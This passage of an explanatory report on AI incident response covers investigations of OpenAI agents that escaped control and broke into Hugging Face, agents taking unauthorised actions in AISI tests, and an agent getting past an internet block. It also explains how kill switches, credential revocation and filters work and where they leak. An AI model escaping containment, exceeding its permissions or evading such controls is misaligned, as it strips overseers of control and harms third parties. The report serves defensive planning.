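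An internal team can start within minutes and knows where the records are, but it works for the people whose decisions it may have to criticise. A hired adviser brings skills and some independence, but the client still chooses the questions. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to help validate its findings, and its technical report describes the firm as an expert retained to assist the company's lawyers. Companies often arrange investigations this way because it can help keep the adviser's work confidential in a lawsuit. Hugging Face also brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

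METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had more freedom. Two METR staff and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They were going to stay for only two days, but OpenAI invited them back after they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data. They received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

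OpenAI chose the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact anything that was not public. METR was satisfied that the report noted any important redactions. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some judgement calls during editing, but it stands by its conclusions.

The biggest limit on METR and Redwood's investigation was that it covered what the agents did but not OpenAI's own investigation process. The late-May sighting also fell outside the agreed dates. The public account of how warnings travelled inside OpenAI therefore comes mainly from OpenAI, even though the outside investigators it invited published a detailed report.

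Terms like these vary between agreements. METR and Redwood also tested OpenAI's internal monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators may get access to source code, training data and discussions with staff. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for one of the four, Apollo Research. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.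 These terms are better for readers, who can at least learn that something is missing and how much it matters.

A public institute can publish without a company's permission, but it is no more independent than a company when it investigates itself. The UK institute, AISI, found that agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of its test runs. The actions began on 25 July, and AISI took about three days to detect them and an hour to contain them. It disclosed that its monitoring was not designed to watch tests as they ran, and that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It also planned an outside review by METR, but the review's scope was still under discussion when AISI disclosed the incident. AISI published a further inquiry of its own on 23 October.

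Regulators are the only investigators in the table that can compel a private company to cooperate. Axios reported that by late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI about the break-in and other states had asked the company to preserve documents. California sued on 16 November. Its attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after hearing from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's timeline, its internal alert came a day before the two companies made the connection.

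The state makes these allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase for claims it has yet to prove. A company spokesperson replied that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The lawsuit could force the disclosure of records that no invited evaluator has seen. But it aims to establish liability and may take years, and an organisation with a faulty system still running needs an answer much sooner.

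### Legal duties to investigate and report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk to report serious incidents to the authorities in the country where they happened. These systems include many that help decide who receives public benefits. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027.

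The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and normally no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes. This rule addresses the conflict between containing an incident and preserving evidence. A software company could break it by retraining the faulty fraud model before informing the authorities.

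If the benefits office were in the EU, it would be the deployer, and a separate provision would require it to tell the software company immediately about any serious incident it identified. But the Act's deadlines start when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. If the welfare adviser's call is entered in the complaints log and goes no further, the 15 days may not start, and an organisation with poor internal reporting could report fewer incidents than a careful one.

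California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies only to developers of the most advanced models, so it would not cover the fraud model. Companies and members of the public can report potential critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The statute requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Attorney General can seek civil penalties for breaches.

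SB 53 defines these incidents narrowly. Most of the definition concerns death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face break-in, so lawyers could argue about whether it qualifies. The law also leaves more of the investigation to the developer, which must publish a framework for identifying and responding to such incidents.

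### Whether staff can talk to outside investigators

Investigators depend on employees to tell them where to look. In October 2026, a dispute over OpenAI's firing of Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety, raised doubts about whether employees there would feel safe doing so. Two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

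Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or put anything in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said she had needed that access for earlier work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it. The three called the reasons a pretext and feared that their dismissal would discourage others from speaking up.

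OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers had violated clear policies on sensitive information. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that each had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It denied firing anyone for raising safety concerns. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI suspected them of leaking information about model designs to an outside safety researcher. Security staff examined their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages with that person. METR declined to comment to NPR.

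The public evidence is not enough to tell which account is right. A company can have good reasons to protect its designs and still leave its staff afraid to talk to investigators. Anthropic, for example, gave METR what it called "employee-like access" in October and told staff to share information, but excluded categories such as model architectures. Employees who know what is excluded can still discuss the rest, but those who have to guess may withhold information investigators need.

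*OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a post by thezvi that largely sides with the researchers, reports that their letter asked OpenAI to explain how employees may work with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". An explanation would be useful whatever the reason for the dismissals. Apollo's November agreement gives a partial answer. Apollo can use what employees tell it, but can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal.

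SB 53 protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers to the Attorney General, federal authorities, or people inside the company who have authority over the employee or the power to investigate. The law does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients. Before inviting an evaluator in, a company should therefore give staff written rules on what they may share, through which channels, and whom to ask when unsure. It should also promise not to punish anyone who follows those rules.

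### Planting a report

The benefits office can plant a false warning to test whether warnings reach a decision-maker. A welfare adviser who has agreed to help phones the public enquiry line and describes three invented clients with the same unexplained hold. The person who answers does not know it is a test. A controller records when the report reaches each new person and when it reaches someone authorised to restrict the model. The controller ends the test before anyone changes a real claim.

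The controller should check what information arrives as well as when. The adviser's important facts are that the clients all work irregular hours and that the holds began after the update. If the duty manager receives only "adviser unhappy about delays", both facts have been lost. Information can be lost at each handover, and the losses compound, as in the phone test.

The office should repeat the test through different routes, including the complaints form, a caseworker and the software company's support desk. Some planted reports should describe ordinary delays that don't need escalation. Otherwise, staff who forward every report would get a perfect score while overwhelming the duty manager with calls.

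A harder version would test for the failure at OpenAI. The controller gives one warning sign to a caseworker, another to the IT department and a third to the complaints team, each too weak by itself to justify a restriction. The office passes if someone connects them within a set time, such as two working days. Most offices would probably find this much harder than passing on one clear report.

If the office plants 12 serious reports in a year and 9 reach a decision-maker in time, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. Each of the three failures would still show where a real warning could get stuck.

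### Reconstructing a past decision

The other test checks whether investigators could reconstruct a past decision. Someone outside the team that runs the model picks an old decision at random, perhaps a payment hold from four months ago, and gives the quality team two working days to explain it. The team has to recover the claim data as it stood that day, the model version, the threshold, the score and the caseworker's response. It then checks whether running the same data through the same version produces the same score. If the system generates text, its answers may vary from run to run, so the team should compare several new answers with the recorded one.

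The sample must be random because staff would naturally pick cases with complete records. It should also include decisions from before the last update and some that depend on records held by the vendor. For each failure, the office should note whether the record never existed, had been deleted, was held by a company that would not release it, or was available but no one could understand it. A longer retention period would prevent only the deletions.

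Retention periods matter because silent failures can take months to surface. If OpenAI had kept its logs for only 30 days, it would have lost all those from before 19 June by the time of the alert on 19 July, including the records behind the late-May sighting. The benefits office should keep its records for at least as long as a claimant has to challenge a decision, plus the time needed to investigate.

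Many of ISACA's respondents were confident that their organisations could investigate an AI incident. An organisation with the same confidence can test it in two days by trying to explain one payment hold.

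## Restricting features and revoking access

If the quality team traces the mistaken payment holds to the update, the duty manager still has to decide what to do. At least eight measures are less drastic than a shutdown.

Some of these measures barely apply to the fraud model, because it only scores claims. Suppose the office also runs an AI agent, a program in which a model chooses steps and carries them out with software tools. The agent reads claimants' letters, updates their records and sends payment instructions to the bank. One day it starts changing the bank details of people who wrote only to report a new address.

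### Eight measures short of shutdown

The table lists the measures roughly from mildest to most severe. The times are estimates for controls that engineers have already built and tested. Without that preparation, most of the measures would take days.

| Measure | What it stops | What keeps running | How fast it acts | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Actions above a cap, such as 20 record changes an hour | Everything under the cap, including harmful actions | Minutes | Raise the cap |
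| Filter | Actions or outputs that match a rule | Anything the filter fails to recognise | Minutes for a fixed rule | Remove the rule and process what it wrongly blocked |
| Human approval for each action | Actions a reviewer rejects or has not reached | Reading, drafting and proposing; errors the reviewer misses | Minutes | Remove the approval step and clear the queue |
| Switching off a feature | One function, wherever the switch applies | All other functions | Minutes | Switch it back on |
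| Limiting who may use it | Use by anyone outside a chosen group | Full service for that group | Minutes to hours | Widen the group |
| Revoking a user | One account's access | Everyone else's access, and the same person's other accounts | Minutes, or until open sessions end | Restore the account |
| Revoking the system's own credentials | Its access to accounts, data and tools | The model itself, and whatever it has already set going | Seconds to hours | Issue new credentials |
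| Rollback | Faults that came with the new version | The older version, with its older faults | Minutes to a day or more | Release a repaired version |

A rate limit reduces harm in proportion to how much it slows the agent. An agent that makes 200 wrong changes an hour will make 600 if staff take three hours to stop it. With a cap of 20 an hour, it will make 60. The cap must already be in place when the trouble starts, and it helps little if a single action, such as deleting a database, can do most of the damage.

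Filters are more reliable when they inspect actions rather than language. A rule that rejects every attempt to write to the bank-details field will work whatever reason the agent gives. A filter that classifies requests as harmful or harmless based on their text may miss a harmful request when it is reworded.

Human approval also slows the system down. If the agent proposes 200 changes an hour and each takes 30 seconds to check, an hour of the agent's work takes 100 minutes to check. With only one reviewer, either the queue grows or the reviewer starts approving changes without reading them.

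An operator can limit who uses a system only if it can tell users apart. Anthropic could not distinguish users by nationality when it withdrew two models from everyone in June 2026. If the agent misreads letters because someone has planted instructions in the documents it consults, rolling it back to last month's version will probably not fix the problem.

### *Deployment corrections* and later practice

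*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out an early version of this graded approach for developers of the most capable models. It sorts the measures into five categories: limits on users, limits on frequency of access, limits on capabilities or features, limits on permitted uses, and shutdown. A developer can combine them, for example by letting only outside auditors keep the ability to retrain a model.

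The paper applies the approach to two invented incidents. In one, a developer lets customers send more prompts per hour, and some of them use the extra capacity to run agents that destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores a limit for everyone except safety-critical customers it approved in advance, and lifts it several months later. In the other, attackers learn to defeat a model's filters faster than the company can repair them. The company considers keeping access open for approved customers, but this would be safe only if their accounts were secure. It concludes that attackers could break into those accounts, so it withdraws the model completely.

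O'Brien and colleagues also urged developers to include these measures in customer contracts, so that a restriction does not break a promise. They limited their proposal to models whose developer controls access, because nobody can enforce such restrictions on a model that people have downloaded. Their table of measures does not give times or ways to reverse each step, although a duty manager would want both.

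The 2023 table includes limits on a model's tools and autonomy, but it has no separate entry for revoking the credentials a system uses. Since then, organizations have had to deal with agents that hold their own logins. Government advice now starts with how much access to grant an agent. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with other government agencies, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access. The benefits office's use of a payment agent would clearly go against that advice, and an office that uses one anyway has more access to revoke when something goes wrong.

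According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), powerful systems run across many computers, so companies are also experimenting with layers of automatic measures that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. O'Brien and colleagues had already suggested automatic triggers for failures that happen too fast for people to respond.

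### Cutting an agent off from its network and its model

On 20 August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents. The advice followed several incidents in which AI systems had acted without permission, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace the interim advice.

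The NCSC advises that an organisation should always be able to halt an agent immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that this may take more than stopping the agent's own process. The NCSC also wants controls that quickly restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model.

An office may need three cuts to stop an AI agent: stopping the program that runs it, cutting the link to its model and cutting its network access. The program, which runs on the office's computers, sends the model a description of the situation, receives an instruction, carries it out with a tool and sends back the result. This loop may repeat hundreds of times. If an engineer stops only the program, a copy of it or a script it launched may keep running elsewhere. Cutting the link to the model prevents new decisions, but a script that is already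 running doesn't need them. Cutting the network prevents the script from reaching outside systems such as a bank's, but an agent whose model runs on the same machine could still damage local files. Each cut covers gaps left by the others, so an office that can make only one should know what the agent or its scripts could still do.

Revoking an agent's access may not stop it immediately, because many services accept a digital token as proof of permission without checking with whoever issued it. If tokens last eight hours, an agent may keep working for up to eight hours after an administrator revokes its access, and for about four on average. Using 15-minute tokens cuts the longest delay to 15 minutes, which is a good reason to follow the NCSC's advice to give credentials the shortest workable life. The NCSC also suggests that an intermediary program, or proxy, can add the credential to each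 request so that the agent never holds it. An administrator can then cut the agent off at the proxy without having to find copies of its keys.

The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity. If the payment agent logs in with a caseworker's account, revoking that account stops the caseworker from working, and the records don't show which of them made a change.

The advice describes four levels of network access, from no restriction to no outside connection with a model that runs locally. Organisations new to agents may want to run them only in office hours until the controls have proved effective. At the benefits office, that would also mean the person who can phone the bank is at work while the agents are running.

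### Actions already in progress

Stopping an agent may not cancel the instructions it has already sent. Suppose the payment agent sends instructions throughout the day and the bank pays them in a batch at 6 p.m. If an administrator revokes the agent's credentials at 3 p.m., the bank will still pay the instructions sent that morning unless someone with authority asks it to cancel them before the deadline. Cancelling payments is a separate power from revoking credentials, so it needs its own row in the authority table.

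A changed record can keep doing harm after the agent is turned off. If the agent has replaced a claimant's bank details, an ordinary payments program will still send next month's payment to the wrong account. Other systems may also have copied the wrong details overnight. Similarly, cutting the fraud model off from payments prevents new holds but leaves existing ones in place until a caseworker releases them.

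The total number of harmful actions is therefore r × T + Q, where r is the hourly rate of harmful actions, T is the number of hours taken to stop the system, and Q is the number of further harmful actions that other systems complete after the stop. With 20 wrong changes an hour for three hours, and 45 scheduled payments that use the changed details, the total is 105. A faster stop reduces r × T, but only people who know about the queued actions can reduce Q.

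Stopping the agent abruptly can also cause harm. If the agent closes an old claim and opens a new one as two separate steps, a stop between them leaves the claimant with no claim. Engineers can avoid this by making the two steps succeed or fail together, or by letting the agent finish a short list of harmless steps before it loses access. The second option is a poor choice if the agent may be working against its operators.

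Most of the work needed to undo an agent's actions has to happen before an incident. The office can delay payment instructions for an hour, so that a stop within that hour prevents the payments. It can store the old value whenever the agent changes a record, and write a reversing step for each kind of action the agent may take. ICAEW's *Setting up an AI agent correctly*, advice from a professional body for accountants, includes the view that users must be able to stop an agent and reverse its actions as soon as something looks wrong. It also recommends keeping backups on disconnected drives that the agent can't reach. Actions that can't be reversed, such as sending an email, are the best candidates for human approval from the start.

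### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timing of OpenAI's response.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Staff watched early use and feedback for two days, and by Sunday they could see the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. This quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. On 29 April chief executive Sam Altman posted that free users were fully back on the old version and that paid users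 would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025).

The update was therefore in use for up to about five days. OpenAI took around three days to notice the problem and one to roll back the update. It had also missed a chance to avoid the problem before the launch, when some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. The company went ahead because its measurements looked good and the users who tried the update liked it.

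The order of the two fixes is worth copying. A changed instruction reached users within hours but dealt with only part of the fault, and the slower rollback then removed the faulty version. The rollback also removed changes meant to improve the model's memory and bring in fresher data. It could not change what the model had already told people who asked it for personal advice.

No regulator appears in OpenAI's account. The company controlled the model and the service, still had the old version, and had a strong reason to act because the fault was embarrassing. A deployer using a vendor's faulty model may lack all of these advantages.

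### Limits on Grok's image editing

In early January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to digitally undress real women and some children in photographs. Many did it by replying to Grok's account on X, Musk's social network. Matthews (2026) reported in The Washington Times that an outside researcher counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour over 24 hours.

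The first limit came on Friday 9 January. X users began receiving messages from Grok that they needed a paid subscription to create or edit images, but its separate app still let people generate them for free, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Even on X, the paywall covered only public replies to the chatbot. TechSpot (2026) found that free users could still edit pictures on the desktop site or by pressing and holding an image in the X app.

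The second limit came on 14 January, when X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. It also promised to block such images on X in places where they are illegal. The next afternoon, The Washington Times found that free users could still alter a picture on X by clicking on it and selecting the edit button. A researcher at AI Forensics, a nonprofit, could still use Grok's own website to put a person in a bikini.

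In a more systematic test, nine Reuters reporters in the US and UK uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and each other to Grok and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts between 14 and 16 January and in 29 of 43 on 27 and 28 January, according to Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Chance could explain the fall from 82 to 67 percent. Three rival chatbots refused all the same or nearly identical requests, so a working filter was evidently possible. Reuters also found that Grok's public account was no longer producing sexualised images in the same volume, which suggests that the limits worked best where everyone could see the results.

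The feature also remained available by other routes. A reporter for The Verge got Grok to undress pictures of himself for free through its app, through X and on its website, according to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*. ProPakistani's *Grok is Still Undressing People After Facing Bans, Just Not Women* (2026) adds that the website did not require an account. Without accounts, xAI could not revoke an abusive user's access there.

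The public record of what led to these steps shows pressure on X more than orders to restrict the feature. Ofcom (2026), the UK regulator for online safety, contacted X on 5 January and demanded an explanation by 9 January, the day the paywall appeared. It opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two days before the second limit. Tech Brew (2026) reports that the European Commission ordered X on 8 January to preserve documents about Grok. Malaysia and Indonesia went further and blocked Grok entirely. X said that its block in the UK was to comply with the law there. Given the timing, Ofcom probably influenced both limits, but X also faced public outrage and calls from three US senators for Apple and Google to remove its apps.

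Ofcom had less power over the other routes. It could investigate images that people shared on X, but Ofcom (2026) explained in February that gaps in the law prevented it from investigating illegal images made in the standalone Grok service. In October, Ofcom said that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, had restricted the standalone service in January after contact with the regulator, blocking images of real people in revealing clothes. This is hard to reconcile with what reporters were getting from Grok in late January. The restriction may have been in place but failed to block some images, or it may have reached only some users. In either case, it could be true that the company had applied a restriction even though people could still make the forbidden images.

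### Trying every channel

A direct test of a restriction is to apply it and then try the forbidden action by every route, including the app, the website, the programming interface that other software uses, partners' products built on the system, and sessions opened before the restriction began. If X had done this on 9 January, it would have found in minutes that the desktop site and the long press still allowed the action.

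The benefits office could test whether it can stop its agent from changing bank details. The test would use invented claimants whose bank accounts belong to the office.

1. Change the details of a test claimant through every channel while the restriction is off. If this fails, a failure later on proves nothing.
2. Leave one session open and one test payment waiting at the bank.
3. Apply the restriction and start a clock.
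4. Attempt the change through every channel immediately, at regular intervals for the rest of the day, and again the next morning.
5. Ask colleagues to carry on with unrelated tasks throughout and to report anything that stops working.
6. Lift the restriction and check that normal service returns.

The results might look like this.

| Channel | When the change stopped working | Unrelated service lost |
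|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers' app | 2 minutes | None |
| Claimants' website | 20 minutes | None |
| Programming interface | 2 minutes | Address changes also failed |
| Charity's advice portal | Still working the next morning | None |
| Session opened beforehand | 8 hours, when the login expired | None |
| Payment already at the bank | The bank paid it | None |

The restriction never fully took effect because the charity's portal used an older version of the interface that the switch didn't cover. An engineer who checked only the caseworkers' app would have recorded a success in two minutes. Logins need to be shorter to prevent another eight-hour session, and the payment problem requires an agreement with the bank about cancellations. The lost address changes also matter because someone who has just moved may miss a letter about their claim. If restrictions regularly break things for other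 people, managers will hesitate to use them.

One attempt per channel is enough to test an on/off switch, but not a filter that judges language or images. Testers should rephrase the request, try another language and change who appears in the picture. Grok's filters seem to have treated men and women differently, and a test that used only photographs of women could have missed this. Even if a filter blocks all 55 varied attempts, it could still plausibly let through about 5 percent of requests. One researcher counted 6,700 images an hour on X. With that many attempts, a 5 percent leak rate would let through about 335 images an hour.

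The office should also break the filter on purpose, for example by disconnecting the program that runs it. A fail-closed filter would then block every change of bank details, whereas a badly designed one would let them all through.

The hardest part is probably listing the channels. The team that built the agent will remember the channels it designed but may forget one used in a trial with a charity two years ago. Access logs and the list of active keys are a better starting point because they include every route that people still use. The office should repeat the test whenever someone adds a channel or the vendor updates the interface.

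## Shutting a system down

If a charity's portal can still change claimants' bank details the morning after a restriction, the duty manager may have to shut the payment agent down. A shutdown stops a system from producing output or taking action. It takes less diagnosis than a restriction because nobody has to know which feature is at fault. But it also stops the system's useful work, so an office with no other way to do that work will hesitate to shut the system down.

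### Measuring stop time

Stop time is the sum of the four parts named earlier:

stop time = detection + acknowledgement + decision + execution

Detection ends when a monitor or a person raises the alarm, and acknowledgement ends when someone responsible starts looking at it. Decision ends when someone with authority orders a stop. Execution ends when the system has stopped, which can be well after an engineer triggers the shutdown.

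On 20 September 2026, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run got past a block on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this about 15 minutes later, and a person acknowledged the alert three minutes after that, according to La Opinión's *OpenAI frena el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados* (2026). Staff stopped the run manually about two and a half hours later. The stop time was therefore about 168 minutes (15 + 3 + 150), and 89 percent of it came after a person had acknowledged the alert.

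Those 150 minutes include both deciding to stop the run and stopping it, but the decision probably took most of that time, since ending a single job rarely takes hours. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that when it didn't, staff were unsure whether it should be stopped at all. They may have assumed that the system had cleared the run because it was still going. If so, the broken automatic stop was worse than having none, and a plain notice that it had failed would have helped.

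The table shows how much time different improvements would have saved, in minutes.

| Case | Detection | Acknowledgement | Decision and execution | Stop time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 15 | 3 | 150 | 168 |
| The alert comes instantly | 0 | 3 | 150 | 153 |
| Staff decide within 30 minutes and the stop takes 35 seconds | 15 | 3 | 31 | 49 |
| The alert itself triggers a 35-second stop | 15 | 0 | 1 | 16 |

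Perfect detection would have saved less than a tenth of the time. The delay did little harm this time, and OpenAI called the incident "a lot less severe" than some earlier ones, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). But a payment agent making 200 wrong changes an hour would have made 500 in the two and a half hours between the acknowledgement and the stop.

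### Whether the 30-minute rule applied

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a 30-minute rule for clearing serious alerts. When monitoring identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause unless they can conclusively clear the alert within that time.

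The rule covers reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, when the model uses tools and is at least as capable as a model called Sol. The September run meets the first two conditions, because OpenAI mentioned the reward signal used in training and the agent had a search tool. OpenAI responded by pausing work on its "most capable models", which suggests this model was one of them.

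It is a little less certain whether the agent had crossed a critical boundary. In its safety case, a written argument that the run was safe, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring gives its top priority, P0, to a comparable case in which agents uploaded a spreadsheet to a public service. The rule very probably covered the September alert too, unless OpenAI graded it lower.

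If it did, the deadline for a pause came 45 to 48 minutes after the agent first got through, depending on whether the clock started with the page or the acknowledgement. Staff missed that deadline by about two hours. They could not have cleared the alert by investigating further, because it was true.

Even a team that follows the rule exactly may take an hour. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects concerning activity, and the teams then have another 30 minutes to clear it. An hour may be tolerable for a training run, but it is slow for an agent that sends payments.

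On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines under which a high-priority alert during training would automatically pause the run and page an on-call person, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The run would stay paused until that person decided to restart it, so confusion about what to do would not prolong the harm. Automatic pauses suit training because engineers can usually resume from a saved copy, and a false alarm wastes only some computing time. The guidelines do not cover models already in use, where an automatic pause could interrupt someone's medical care.

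OpenAI extended the pause to all training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models, because other runs relied on the same network controls. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, which puts the start on 20 September. But Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to halt hours after a company disclosure on Friday 25 September. If Condon's timing is right, other runs may have continued for five days behind a control that OpenAI knew had failed. An organisation should therefore measure how long it takes to stop the system that misbehaved and, separately, how long it takes to stop every other system with the same weakness.

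### How Control Room works

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026) sets out the sequence.

1. A researcher's job registers with Control Room, names the approved safety case it falls under and receives a job number.
2. Whenever the job wants output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
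3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue. If the answer is yes, the model produces its output.
4. A person or a monitoring system orders a stop, and Control Room marks the job number as stopped.
5. The next time the engine checks, Control Room refuses permission and the job gets nothing more from the model.

The shutdown does not depend on the job's own code. Researchers write that code themselves and change it often, so a stop command inside it would be easy to break or leave out. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that inference engines are fewer and more uniform, which makes them a better place for the control.

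A stop can take up to 35 seconds because of caching, which means storing a recent answer and reusing it. Without caching, an engine that handles 100 requests a second for one job would check with Control Room 3,000 times in half a minute. Caching an approval for that long reduces this to one check, but the engine keeps acting on the approval after someone has withdrawn it. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

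Control Room is fail-closed, so engines refuse every request if the service breaks down. On 10 November this applied only to research on frontier models, with other research due to follow within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. OpenAI also checks continually for models running outside the system, which is essential because Control Room can block only jobs that request permission to run.

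The job's own code keeps running after a stop because Control Room cuts only the connection between a program and its model, one of the three cuts described earlier.

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives the order. If staff in September had spent 149 of the 150 minutes deciding, Control Room would have saved them less than a minute. It would have saved far more time if the monitor had issued the order automatically, which the new system allows. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not disclosed how often it has used Control Room to end jobs, or released independent results on how it performs under different conditions.

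The figure also applies only to research. OpenAI serves customers through separate infrastructure with its own tools for taking models down, so a benefits office whose vendor uses an OpenAI model can't assume that anyone could stop the model in 35 seconds.

### Kill functions in trading

Stock trading firms have been dealing with runaway software for much longer. Shortly before 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, installed new order-handling code on seven of its eight servers and missed the eighth. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function, and the eighth server still contained that function. When the market opened that day, orders reaching the eighth server activated the old function, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer detected when a customer's order was complete. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades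 while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the response in a 2013 order against Knight. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error with the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which set off the old function on those servers too.

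That last mistake is a strong argument for having a simple off switch. Knight's engineers had to guess whether the fault came from the new code before rolling it back, but cutting the servers off from the market would have worked whatever the cause.

Knight was already subject to the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5. The rule requires brokers to set automatic limits that reject orders above a certain size or beyond a customer's credit, and to keep those limits under their direct and exclusive control. Brokers must review their controls every year, and the chief executive must certify them. Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case the SEC brought under the rule.

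EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue. A firm must know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client sent each order. Its compliance staff must always have direct access to the kill function or be able to contact someone who does. Its monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds of the triggering event.

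The regulation also sets two yearly requirements: firms must assess and validate their own trading systems, algorithms and controls, and they must test their business continuity arrangements. The risk management function writes the validation report, and senior management approves it. Few of ISACA's respondents knew of regular testing like this for AI at their organisation. A yearly validation can still become paperwork, so a useful check is whether anyone has triggered a shutdown and timed it.

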